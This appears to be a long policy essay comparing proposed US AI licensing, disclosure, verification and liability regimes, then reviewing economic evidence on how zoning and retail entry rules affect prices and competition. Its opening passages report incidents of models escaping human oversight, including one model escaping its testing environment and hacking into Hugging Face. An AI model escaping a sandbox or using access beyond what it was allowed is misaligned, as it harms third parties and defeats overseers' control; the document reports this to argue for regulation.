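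Testing models before internal use would address risks that arise before a release license applies. In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), cited recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight. In one such incident, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Lieu, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A release license would not have prevented that escape, because it happened during testing. Preventing another would require security rules for the testing itself, like those in *Certified Safe*'s Training Authorization.

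The SAFE AI Act combines a clause on limiting the growth of capabilities or inputs with a power to require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think these provisions together would allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would restrict how a company works, regardless of what its finished model could do. This part of the bill is the closest to Amodei's November proposals.

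The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a developer could by then match today's models with a quarter of the compute, so the regulator would need the power to lower any compute threshold set when the bill passed.

The sponsors present these powers as limited. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises due process, civil penalties, and emergency orders only for a "serious and immediate danger". Representative Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, says companies should have to show they have "done their homework". The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would apply even if nobody had found a danger.

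### Replies to the charge of protectionism

The most common reply is that a license would apply only to companies that already spend enormous sums. Anderljung and colleagues aim their proposal at a "subset of resource-intensive AI efforts". *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024 and projected that it would reach $1 billion by 2027. Sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act, which relies on transparency and audits, make a similar point. A release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte says that covering only developers with substantial research spending would let smaller innovators continue their work.

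This is a good answer to the claim that licensing would crush ten-person start-ups, but not to the worry about mid-sized challengers. A threshold based on spending would also answer Sacks's complaint about fixed compute thresholds, though it would exempt anyone who built a dangerous model cheaply.

Supporters can also argue that the burden would fall on incumbents first. The leading company's newest model would be the first to face each new test, and by the time a follower applied, the regulator would know what to look for and how long the review should take. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also slow the leader while others caught up. But these advantages depend on followers facing the same rules as the leader. If officials raised the standard after approving the leader's model, or delayed the followers' applications, the leader would have the market to itself for longer.

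Several of these authors also worry about power and competition. Amodei wants safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and he cites the East India Company as a business that took on the powers of a state. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. *Certified Safe* treats competition as a separate problem for any approval system and recommends security rules for the regulator's staff and information, partly to protect competition. Anderljung and colleagues, whose paper had six lead authors, including two from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, warn against overregulation and want groups beyond the industry to help develop the standards.

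A bolder reply is that even an agency under the industry's influence would be safer than no agency. Jacobs says that companies now "write their own rules", and on that view a regulator that listened to them too much would still be an improvement. It could at least demand test results and record who approved what. Whether this is right depends on how the industry uses its influence. If incumbents keep rivals out, the public pays higher prices, but dangerous models may still fail the tests. The greater risk to safety is that incumbents get the tests made easier, which would leave the public with little protection and perhaps a false belief that it is well protected.

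The FAA itself shows how the second outcome can happen. It delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Airlines and foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's approval. The agency could still ground the plane and require changes before it flew again, but it grounded the plane only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

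A weak law could also leave the government with less power than it has now. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department has already used an export law, however awkwardly, to shut down two Anthropic models. Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. An agency under the industry's influence is much more likely to be better than no agency if it adds to existing safeguards instead of replacing them. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would both leave stronger state laws in force.

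## The case for oversight without a permission requirement

The state AI laws that the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would leave in force take a middle position. They impose legal duties on the largest developers but don't require permission for anything, including releasing a model. This position has gained ground since 2023, when OpenAI was openly calling for licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write, publish and follow safety frameworks.

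If officials can't refuse permission, companies have less to gain from lobbying them to keep rivals out, and start-ups don't have to survive a wait for approval. Whether the public is still protected depends on what replaces licensing. Supporters have proposed public disclosure, rules that apply to whole companies, private inspectors and lawsuits, usually in combination.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

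California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The July 2026 FRONTIER Act would have replaced such state laws with a federal one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists these two laws and Illinois's similar SB 315 as its targets.

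Under these laws, a company chooses its own safety methods. Lawmakers therefore don't have to settle technical questions that only the industry can answer, and a small lab doesn't have to copy a large lab's procedures. Publication also lets academics, reporters and rivals compare a company's promises with its conduct, so a captured agency would find it harder to hide a bad result. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could also sign up to receive incident reports and could sue developers themselves, although a federal suit over the same violations would pause theirs.

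One obvious weakness is that a company can comply with its plan by promising very little. The July bill would have let a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for the plans. It would also have allowed larger fines. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount that a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The July bill would have allowed fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

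Even full disclosure can't stop a dangerous release. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies said that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and that the government, not the companies, should set them.

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the chief task of regulation, at least for now, may be to find out how large the risks are. That was a good reason to start with disclosure when nobody could say what the dangers would be. It is less persuasive for hacking, where Amodei saw enough evidence from Mythos Preview to ask for more than disclosure.

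### Rules for companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main proposal is that the law should cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing, whatever the size of any particular model. They illustrate the problem with compute thresholds using SB 1047, a California bill that relied on one and that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

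Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computation one model uses to generate training data for another, and the work repeated when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, lawmakers would have to decide whether the law also covers a small model built on that design. Companies understand these questions better than officials do, and each benefits from answers that keep its models below the threshold. Companies can manipulate total spending figures to some extent too, but accountants have long experience checking them.

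Rules for companies can cover conduct that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as how a lab protects its algorithmic secrets or whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They could also have applied to the escape of GPT-5.6 Sol, which happened during testing. A covered company wouldn't have to file a new application for every model, and small companies would be exempt.

But regulating companies doesn't by itself remove the need for permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to financial services and insurance, where American law has long regulated firms. Banks need a charter to open and insurers need a license. They don't need official consent for each loan or policy, but a newcomer still needs a regulator's approval to enter the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach is compatible with light or strict duties, so a legislature could use it to require either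 disclosure or licensing.

### Verifiers licensed by the government

Another idea is to license private regulators instead of developers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The proposal was first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a company the proposal would regulate.

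Some proponents of private AI regulators think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards bodies have the skill but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their plan leaves that decision to elected governments and has private regulators compete to find the best methods. A private regulator of banks, for instance, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions. Competition should also hold down the price of oversight, which would help smaller developers.

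Private regulators might compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit them against the required outcomes. This could work well for fraud, because a bank handles millions of transactions and an auditor can count how many fraudulent ones got through. Auditing outcomes is much harder for catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator approves 20 models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. There is an 82 percent chance that none of them will, which would leave the regulator with a perfect record. The government would have to judge the quality of the regulator's tests instead, which requires much of the expertise the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

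*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. A developer that met a private body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse its models. The government would authorize and oversee several competing bodies. A start-up could decline to join and remain open to lawsuits, so the scheme creates no formal barrier to entry. However, the protection would be worth most to companies with many users, and large customers might insist that start-ups get certified anyway. People hurt by a certified model's misuse would also lose a way to recover damages from its developer.

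The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of outside check, auditing and verification, and makes verification compulsory only for the very largest developers. An auditor would report each year on whether a large developer had followed its own safety plan. An independent verification organization (IVO) would report at least every six months on whether a very large developer's plan and safeguards were good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier a lot of room for judgment.

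A verifier chosen and paid by the company it checks has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor until the company collapsed in 2001, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. The problem may be worse in AI because there are few clients. A verifier with two clients would lose half its income if one of them left. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts whether it makes sense to build a private industry to assess roughly five labs, and suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent.

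The July bill had several protections against this. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. That gives verifiers a reason to report faults even when the developer would prefer silence, though it may also encourage them to list many trivial ones. These rules would help most where a failure eventually becomes visible, so the difficulty with rare disasters remains.

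Opponents of regulation could object that this only moves the discretion from models to verifiers. Officials would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before licensing it. If they approved only one or two applicants, those verifiers could profit from the lack of competition, and developers might have to queue for them. If they approved none, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin, because the bill gave developers a year from the licensing of the first verifier with room for a client. The office implementing the bill would be busy from the start, with three sets of regulations to write within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for doing so little to establish that office.

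A voluntary version of outside checking is already under way. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is nonbinding and sets an end-of-year deadline for hiring auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The audits may be useful, but a company that disliked its auditor's findings could leave the accord without breaking the law.

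### Liability after harm

Liability does not require developers to get approval in advance. Under a duty of care, an injured person generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions and that this failure caused the injury. California's SB 1047 would have set out such a duty for mass casualties and very costly damage, and let the state's attorney general sue for damages. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 also included a duty of care, along with a power to block unsafe models.

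Companies would find it harder to capture this system, because decisions would be spread among many judges and juries. They could still influence what counts as reasonable, because courts often look at industry practice, and the frontier AI industry is a handful of leading labs. If those labs all skip an expensive precaution, a victim will have more trouble showing that a reasonable developer would have taken it. A legislature can reduce this problem by writing the standard itself. In a related criticism, the Institute for Security and Technology says the framework it annotated calls for liability for severe harms but doesn't turn that principle into a workable standard.

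Liability and disclosure work better together. A court can measure a developer's conduct against its published safety plan, and incident reports can show what the developer knew. The threat of damages gives the developer a reason to write a serious plan. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability without a blanket exemption as the way to attach consequences to a developer's other duties. Ball's proposal would give up part of that pressure to reward developers for joining.

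Liability may be enough for ordinary harms. In a catastrophe, however, compensation arrives after people have died, and it may run out. Victims may also be unable to prove that an attacker needed the model's help. Liability could still deter some of the carelessness that leads to catastrophes, but it can't stop a company that has misjudged the danger.

### How close the FRONTIER Act comes to licensing

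The July bill combined disclosure, a company-size test and licensed verifiers. It also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold for harm was more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same as in Anthropic's later draft. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million a day.

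Unlike a license applicant, a developer could release a model without anyone's approval, and might release several between six-monthly reports. But the verifier had access to the company's records at any time and had to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, so the government might learn of a problem before release. If it learned afterward and the weights were already public, the order would come too late.

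One clause looked more like a license, but it worked much more like business registration than drug approval. A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement every year and paying a fee. The statement covered only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials could not reject a company because they thought its models unsafe.

A power to block can also become informal licensing. A cautious company facing possible fines of $10 million a day might ask for unofficial approval before each release, and officials might come to expect companies to ask. Developers would then wait for approval without written criteria or deadlines. The July bill limited this risk by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have curbed improvised uses of other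 laws, such as the export law that Commerce used against two Anthropic models, but it would also have given the government fewer options in a crisis.

Much of the criticism in July was about overriding state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that this override would have lasted three years. The override in the July bill was narrower, covering transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it had no end date. *Congress moves at tech pace* warned that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the ban on state ones could survive, leaving neither in force. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires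 Critical Changes* also objected that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

Trahan's later revision doesn't override stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It also has less Republican support. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors for the July bill, but Representative Jay Obernolte, who led that bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revision.

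The missing standards make the revision lighter than a licensing law, but they also give officials more discretion over whether to block a model. Critics of licensing fear that kind of discretion, and an incumbent could try to use it against a rival. But the incumbent would have to persuade the government to act against a particular model, whereas under a licensing law it could gain just as much if officials failed to act on the rival's application.

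## How land-use limits affect prices

Economists usually estimate the value of permission to build by calculating the zoning tax, the part of a home's price that the cost of construction and a little extra land doesn't explain. No government collects this tax. Buyers and tenants pay it through higher prices, and economists disagree about how much limits on building contribute to those prices.

### Adding a floor in Manhattan

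The gap between price and building cost is easiest to calculate for an apartment tower, because adding a floor takes no extra land. *Why Is Manhattan So Expensive?* (Glaeser, Gyourko and Saks, 2005) compares the prices of 23,060 Manhattan condominiums sold between 1984 and 2002 with the cost of building one more story. By the end of that period, the average condominium sold for over $600 a square foot. An extra floor would have cost about $275 a square foot, which the paper rounds up to $300 to be cautious. Builders could apparently have sold each added floor for twice what it cost, yet they were putting up shorter buildings than before. The share of new apartments in buildings of more than 20 stories fell from a peak of 80 percent in the 1970s to 44 percent in the 1990s.

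Glaeser and colleagues also considered whether dominant builders or technical difficulty could be limiting supply. More than 100 apartment builders had their headquarters in Manhattan alone, most with fewer than ten employees, so a few firms were unlikely to be holding back construction. Technical difficulty was also an unlikely cause, since builders had put up tall buildings decades earlier. Business tenants want low rents and have political influence, so one would expect weaker limits on office construction than on housing. Consistent with this, office buildings sold for about 1.5 times their construction cost in 2000, compared with 1.9 times for condominiums.

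This is still an argument by elimination, and it can't show which rule is responsible. The gap between price and construction cost also depends on demand, because a limit on building has little effect on prices unless many people want to move in. In 1996, Manhattan condominiums sold for only 17 percent more than the cost of construction, but by 2001 they sold for twice the cost. The rules are unlikely to have tightened enough in five years to explain the rise.

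### The land under a house

A house needs its own land, so for houses the sum has one more term:

P = C + qA + Z

P is the price of the house, C is the cost of building it, A is the area of the lot, q is the market value of one extra square foot of land, and Z is the zoning tax. The hardest term to estimate is q, which is what a household would pay per square foot for a slightly larger yard. This can be far less than a builder would pay for land with the right to put a house on it.

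Without limits on building, the price of land as extra yard and its price as a building site should converge. If part of a yard is worth $10 a square foot to its owner and $50 to a builder, the owner can profit by selling it, and the gap closes as more owners sell. A persistent gap suggests that something is stopping owners from dividing their lots. A fine view or a boom in software jobs can make land expensive, but it doesn't explain why owners would turn down a profitable sale.

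Gyourko and Krimmel (2021), in *The Impact of Local Residential Land Use Restrictions on Land Values*, analyze the sale of a vacant site in Marin County, north of San Francisco. The buyer paid $9,701,312 for just under four acres and planned to build 12 houses, so the land cost $808,443 per house. This version of the calculation omits construction cost because a builder subtracts it before deciding what to bid.

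Gyourko and Krimmel estimated the land's value as yard from the 1,000 nearest recent home sales, measuring how much prices rose with lot size after allowing for differences in the houses' size, age and location. They put it at $24.06 per square foot. New houses nearby stood on lots averaging 13,107 square feet, so a lot of that size was worth about $315,354 as yard. The remaining $493,089 per house is the zoning tax. For a site in the suburbs of Atlanta, the same calculation gives a zoning tax of $38,489 ($67,499 minus $29,010).

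Gyourko and Krimmel repeated the calculation for 3,640 land sales in 24 metropolitan areas between 2013 and 2018. The median zoning tax on a quarter-acre lot was about $410,000 in San Francisco, between $150,000 and $200,000 in Los Angeles, New York and Seattle, and just over $100,000 in San Jose. In twelve other areas, including Atlanta, Dallas and Phoenix, it was less than $25,000. Homes in Denver cost about $170,000 more than homes in Atlanta, but the two areas' zoning taxes were within $2,000 of each other, so the zoning tax isn't just a measure of high home prices.

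One weakness is that dividing a lot can be difficult even when it is legal, because many houses stand in the middle of their yards and no builder can use the strip around the edge. But houses in Atlanta and Dallas have yards too, so this can't easily explain why the gap is so much larger in San Francisco. The precise amounts are less certain, because the San Francisco figure comes from only 69 sales, and for about four-fifths of all the sales, Gyourko and Krimmel had to estimate how many houses the buyer intended to build.

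### Putting a price on the permit

In Los Angeles, some owners get a plot approved for building and then sell it with the permits ready to issue, so the buyer can start building at once. *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) uses these sales to price the permits directly.

Soltas and Gruber found that permits raised the price of vacant land by 50 percent, or $48 per square foot. Comparing plots with and without permits could mislead, because owners might seek permits mainly for their best land. Soltas and Gruber instead looked at plots that owners had listed more than once, and compared the change in price when a plot gained its permits with the change on plots that still had none. Prices began to rise about two years before approval, which is also when sellers' listings began to mention pending applications. If the neighborhoods had simply been improving,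 prices would probably have started rising earlier and more gradually.

Most of the extra money a buyer pays for land with permits is for avoiding the wait for approval. Suppose a plot would sell for $1.5 million with permits and $1 million without them. If approval takes three years and the buyer could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, $1.5 million in three years is worth about $1.13 million today. The wait therefore accounts for about $370,000 of the $500,000 difference, and the other $130,000 reflects the trouble of getting the permits and the risk of being refused.

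Soltas and Gruber base their own calculation on how quickly buyers finished building. About 35 percent of plots without permits had a finished building within four years, and the rate for similar plots with permits was 8 to 12 percentage points higher. At a 10 percent return, avoiding the delay and the risk of never finishing would justify a premium of 27 to 45 percent. The rest of the 50 percent premium would be the cost of dealing with the procedure, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that time and risk explain the whole premium.

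Some of the premium may reflect things other than permission. The buyer also gets finished plans, and Soltas and Gruber estimate that architects' and engineers' work costs 12.6 percent of the value of the unpermitted land. If the buyer would have needed all of that work anyway, it accounts for a quarter of the premium. An approved plot is also less likely to have hidden problems, such as contaminated soil, and they calculate that this lower risk could explain up to 40 percent of the premium. However, the permits cover only one design. A buyer who wants a different building has to start again, so the premium understates what a more flexible permit would be worth.

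The median Los Angeles home sold for about 120 percent more than its construction cost in 2024, and Soltas and Gruber attribute roughly a third of that gap to permitting. The fraction follows from the premium on approved land. If land is worth 100 without a permit and 150 with one, the permit accounts for 50 of the 150. The gap between price and construction cost is broader than Gyourko and Krimmel's zoning tax because it includes the ordinary value of land, so the other two-thirds reflects both limits on what owners may build and the natural scarcity of plots near the ocean or good jobs.

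The permit premium is also mostly a cost, not a rent. Los Angeles doesn't cap the number of permits, and Soltas and Gruber estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the plots sold with permits are sold by specialists, who buy land to get it approved and resell it. The premium covers the years and money they spend on each plot. In the lake example, it resembles the $5,000 rescue launch more than the $400,000 boat permit. An approval process can therefore make a product much more expensive without making anyone rich.

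The premium doesn't separate out the cost of officials' discretion. It covers both the discretionary planning approval that large projects in Los Angeles need first and the building permit that follows, which is granted by right.

### Do constraints explain differences between cities?

Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, compared US metropolitan areas where building is more and less constrained, using four standard measures, including an index of local regulation from the Wharton School. They found that between 2000 and 2020, a given rise in a city's total income went with the same rise in house prices in both groups, and with the same growth in the number of homes. If limits on building raise prices, growing demand should instead push prices up most where building is hardest and add the most homes where it is easiest.

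They then divided the growth in homes by the growth in prices to get the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which the housing stock grows when prices rise by 1 percent. The elasticity was about 1 in both groups. The pattern was the same for rents, for the period since 1980, and for the jump in demand after remote work spread.

The economist Salim Furth objected that total income isn't a clean measure of demand, because a city that blocks new housing keeps workers out and so holds down its total income. Louie and colleagues call this objection incorrect in their *Response to Furth (2025)*. They argue that anything that raises demand raises both prices and construction, and the ratio between the two still shows how readily a city builds. They also got the same result using income per person, which answers Furth's objection well.

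Their test could still go wrong if building had become easier in the constrained cities just as incomes there were rising. For that to explain the result, construction in San Francisco would have had to improve, relative to Austin, by just enough to hide the effect of San Francisco's stricter limits. Louie and colleagues reasonably think this far-fetched. Furth raised other objections, including that the test should concentrate on very large cities and that some of the estimates show faster price growth in constrained cities.

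The larger dispute is over what the result means for policy. In an FAQ, Louie and colleagues deny claiming that housing supply doesn't matter. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they say that "measured" constraints fail to explain the differences between cities, but still suggest that relaxing regulation may not make housing more affordable. Murray and Helm observed that everyone seemed to read the original paper in line with their prior views.

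The evidence doesn't fully support the suggestion about affordability. A comparison between cities can't detect a burden that they all share, and Glaeser and Gyourko argued in 2025 that limits on building had tightened in every metropolitan area. The standard measures may also be poor, since Soltas and Gruber point out that indexes of regulation record the written rules and may miss what happens at the permit office. Their own estimate compares the same plot before and after approval, so it doesn't depend on an index.

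Gyourko and Krimmel's results are more vulnerable to this dispute. They blame regulation partly because their zoning taxes are highest where a newer version of the Wharton index is highest. If the index doesn't predict how readily a city builds, the gap between the two prices of land would remain, but there would be less evidence that regulation causes it. The dispute doesn't affect the Manhattan gap, which Glaeser and colleagues calculated without any index of regulation.

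### The cost to the national economy

Limits on building might also reduce what a country produces. *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2018) says that higher productivity in the San Francisco Bay Area now mainly raises house prices instead of adding homes and workers, so people who would have produced more there work elsewhere.

In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2019), Hsieh and Moretti tried to measure this loss with a model of 220 metropolitan areas. They concluded that housing constraints had lowered US growth by 36 percent between 1964 and 2009, and calculated that relaxing the rules in three productive cities would raise the country's output by 3.7 percent.

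The economist Bryan Caplan found several large miscalculations behind these numbers, and Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* reports that both authors confirmed them. In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a comment in the journal that published the original paper, Greaney (2026) tried to replicate the 3.7 percent figure and found that the change would lower output. Greaney traced the discrepancy to errors in the computer code.

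Greaney also found a deeper problem in Hsieh and Moretti's model. Its results depended on whether a city's population was counted in single people or in thousands, which shouldn't affect how much the economy produces. In the corrected model, relaxing the rules still raised output, but by about a hundredth of the original estimate. In a $30 trillion economy, that is about $11 billion a year instead of $1.1 trillion. Hsieh did not concede, and Bet On It reprinted his negative referee report on the critique.

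Neither of the original figures is safe to cite as the cost of zoning. It is still plausible that zoning lowers national output by keeping workers out of more productive cities. If 4 percent of workers moved to cities where each of them produced 25 percent more, national output would rise by 1 percent. But nobody knows how many would move, or whether they would be that much more productive. The evidence that building limits raise local prices is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the national loss.

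### Who gains and who loses

The clearest winners are people who owned homes before the limits began to restrict construction. NBER's *Why is Manhattan Housing So Expensive?* (2004), a summary of the Manhattan research, describes regulation as a transfer of property rights from landowners to existing residents, who have a strong incentive to limit new building. Residents may also gain light and quiet, which the zoning tax doesn't include. Owners can't realize much of their gain until they leave the city or move to a smaller home, because their next home is expensive too. Recent buyers paid for the restriction in the purchase price, like the person who bought a boat permit for $400,000.

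Owners of vacant land may gain or lose, because a rule against apartments on their own plot lowers its value, while similar rules across the rest of the city raise it. Builders make only ordinary profits, because competition among them bids up the price of land. Glaeser and colleagues add that much of the difference between price and construction cost goes on legal bills, lobbying and the expense of holding land during long delays. A higher price for an existing home moves money from the buyer to the seller, but nobody benefits when land sits idle during those delays.

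Renters pay more without owning anything that rises in value. Newcomers pay the higher price or stay away, and those who stay away can't vote in the city. They may benefit most when a city allows more building. Louie and colleagues cite earlier models in which so many people move in that rents hardly fall. The new arrivals would still be better off, though existing renters would see little change.

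Faster approval could also benefit landowners before it benefits renters. Soltas and Gruber calculate that if Los Angeles built as quickly as Raleigh or Fort Worth, it would save the equivalent of 21 percent of construction costs, and land prices might rise by as much as 25 percent. Renters would gain only if the saving led to more homes, and the city's latest permitting reforms have had little apparent effect on construction.

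## How land-use limits affect competition

Critics of AI licensing expect a costly permit to leave a market with fewer, larger firms that charge more. Economists have tested this on shops, hotels and home builders, which all need official permission to build. Limits on building seem to keep rivals out and raise prices. But they don't always make the surviving firms richer, and in American home building they may keep firms small.

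### French boards that could refuse a shop

Before 1974, anyone opening a large shop in France needed only a building permit. The Loi Royer, which parliament adopted to protect small shopkeepers, required anyone planning a store of more than 1,500 square meters (1,000 in smaller towns) to get approval from a local board as well. Nine of each board's 20 voting members represented shopkeepers and craftsmen, nine were local politicians and two represented consumers. Possible competitors could therefore hold almost half the votes. The boards approved only about 40 percent of applications.

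Bertrand and Kramarz (2002), in *Does Entry Regulation Hinder Job Creation?*, used records of some 16,000 applications to open shops, made between 1975 and 1998. They compared approvals with retail employment in France's 95 départements, administrative areas that each had their own board. Average approval rates ranged from about 10 to 70 percent. Bertrand and Kramarz followed each département over time, so lasting differences such as size couldn't produce the result, and they allowed four years for an approved shop to open.

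Approvals might still follow the local economy instead of shaping it, because a board may approve applications more often when it expects shopping to grow. The number of applications can also be misleading, because a strict board discourages some companies from applying, while a refusal may prompt several others to apply for the same opening.

Bertrand and Kramarz used election results to deal with both problems. French shopkeepers leaned toward the two main right-wing parties, and politicians usually held the deciding votes on the boards. Boards approved more floor space where and when the Socialists had done well. Bertrand and Kramarz therefore estimated the effect on jobs using only the differences in approvals that earlier elections predicted. This method works if past votes affected retail jobs only through the boards. That assumption is reasonable because local politicians controlled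 little else that mattered to shops, and the predicted approvals had no effect on jobs in hotels and restaurants.

A 10 percent increase in approved floor space raised retail employment by about 0.8 percent in the simple comparison and about 1.3 percent in the one based on elections. Bertrand and Kramarz calculate that a département that raised its approval rate from 30 to 50 percent of applications would gain about 7 percent more retail jobs. Their estimates of the total jobs the law prevented range from 3 percent of jobs in food shops to 15 percent of all retail jobs. For the low estimate, they assume one extra store in each of about 700 towns where a board had turned down a food store. For the high one, they assume that every rejected store would have opened.

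The study's evidence on competition is weaker. By its estimates, raising the approval rate from 30 to 50 percent would lower food prices by about 0.9 percent and cut the largest food chain's market share by roughly 3 percentage points. But the price data cover only 1994 to 1998, and neither estimate uses the election method. The market shares also count only stores that the boards had approved. In a département with one approved store, the largest chain would have a 100 percent share by definition, so part of the link between few approvals and high concentration results from how the shares are calculated.

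Individual applications are more revealing. Once a board had approved a food store in a town, an applicant with a different brand name was about 5 percent less likely to succeed. This fits a suspicion, reported by Bertrand and Kramarz, that established chains used a law meant for small shopkeepers to keep out other chains. The national trend proves little about the boards. The five largest food retailers raised their share of the French market from 42 to 52 percent between 1988 and 1996, but the top five in Britain gained just as much.

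### Italian ceilings on floor space

Italy's limits were closer to a true quota. A 1998 law let small shops open without authorization but required each region to write a plan for large stores. Most regions set a ceiling on the new floor space that each province could authorize. Once developers had used it up, nobody else could open a large store until the next plan. Three regions (Piedmont, Emilia-Romagna and Marche) set no ceiling.

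In *Entry Barriers in Retail Trade* (2009), Schivardi and Viviano compared retailers' results in each province before and after 2000, when the plans took effect. A ceiling measures strictness better than an approval rate because the region sets it before anyone applies, so a later rush of applicants to a booming province can't affect it. Schivardi and Viviano did not find that regions had set tighter ceilings where shops were already very profitable. Officials said they had been short of time and had used rules of thumb. Tight ceilings were also unrelated to trends in retailers' profits before the law, and to profits in hotels and restaurants after it.

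Schivardi and Viviano compared a province at the 75th percentile of strictness with one at the 25th. Among retailers with 20 to 99 employees, profit margins were about 8 percent higher in the stricter province, so a shop that would have kept 5 percent of its sales as profit kept 5.4 percent. Sales per hour worked were about 3 percent lower, and retailers in provinces with tighter ceilings were less likely to spend money on software. Food prices were 0.3 percentage points higher.

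This is good evidence of a rent, because retailers that earn more by running better shops should also sell more per hour worked, and these retailers sold less. Hourly labor costs were about 1 percent higher in the strict province, so employees may have shared in the gain, although a different mix of workers could also explain the difference.

The study's main weakness is that it leaves out the biggest chains, because the Italian statistics agency didn't release data on firms with 100 or more employees. The size of the harm from the ceilings is also uncertain. When Schivardi and Viviano used right-wing votes to predict the ceilings, much as Bertrand and Kramarz had done in France, the estimated effect on these retailers' margins more than doubled and the estimated effect on their productivity grew more than fivefold. The effects were in the same direction under both methods.

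Limits on large shops may not even help small ones. Schivardi and Viviano describe British research on a 1996 planning change that made it harder to open big stores outside towns. Chains responded by opening more small stores, which competed directly with independent shops. A rule that protects existing businesses from one kind of rival can therefore expose them to another.

Using OECD data, Pozzi and Schivardi's survey *Entry Regulation in Retail Markets* found that richer countries had generally loosened their rules on retail entry over the previous 15 years, though the rules still differed widely between countries.

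### Texas hotels and the cost of opening

A hotel has to be where its guests want to stay, so a rule that keeps one competitor out of a town can be worth a lot to the hotels already there. Suzuki (2010), in *Land Use Regulation as a Barrier to Entry*, studied Texas tax records on six mid-priced chains in 40 counties from 1990 to 2005 and found that a hotel with one rival from another chain took in about 23 percent less revenue than it would have alone in the market. Suzuki quotes a developer who said that a builder who gets through difficult zoning often ends up with "a hotel with desirable barriers to entry."

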